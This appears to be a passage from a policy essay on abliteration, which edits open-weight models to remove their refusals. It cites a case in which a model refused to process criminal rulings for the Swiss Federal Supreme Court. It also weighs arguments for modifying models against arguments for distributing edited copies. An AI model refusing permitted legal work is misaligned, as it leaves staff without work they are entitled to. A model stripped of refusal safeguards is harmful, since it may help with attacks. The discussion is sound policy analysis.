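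Over-refusal also affects people with no interest in attacks. In the tests for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, abliteration removed a model's refusals to process criminal rulings. A one-sentence system prompt, tested on a smaller sample, halved the refusals without any edit, so an organization with the same problem has reason to try a prompt first. If that doesn't work, keeping an edited model on the organization's own machines for staff use only, as the court does, has advantages over a public release.

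Some defenders of open modification object to central control over refusals. The developer of the abliteration program told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that the powerful would entrench their position if only they had unrestricted models. This objection has some merit, since an edit that lets a model discuss Tibetan independence removes a restriction that many people would call censorship. But the same edit usually also removes the refusal to help with an attack, so the argument supports the right to modify a model better than it supports distributing edited copies to everyone.

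The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Companies can get those benefits without removing refusal, and customer checks at a service that sells edited models would not remove those benefits.
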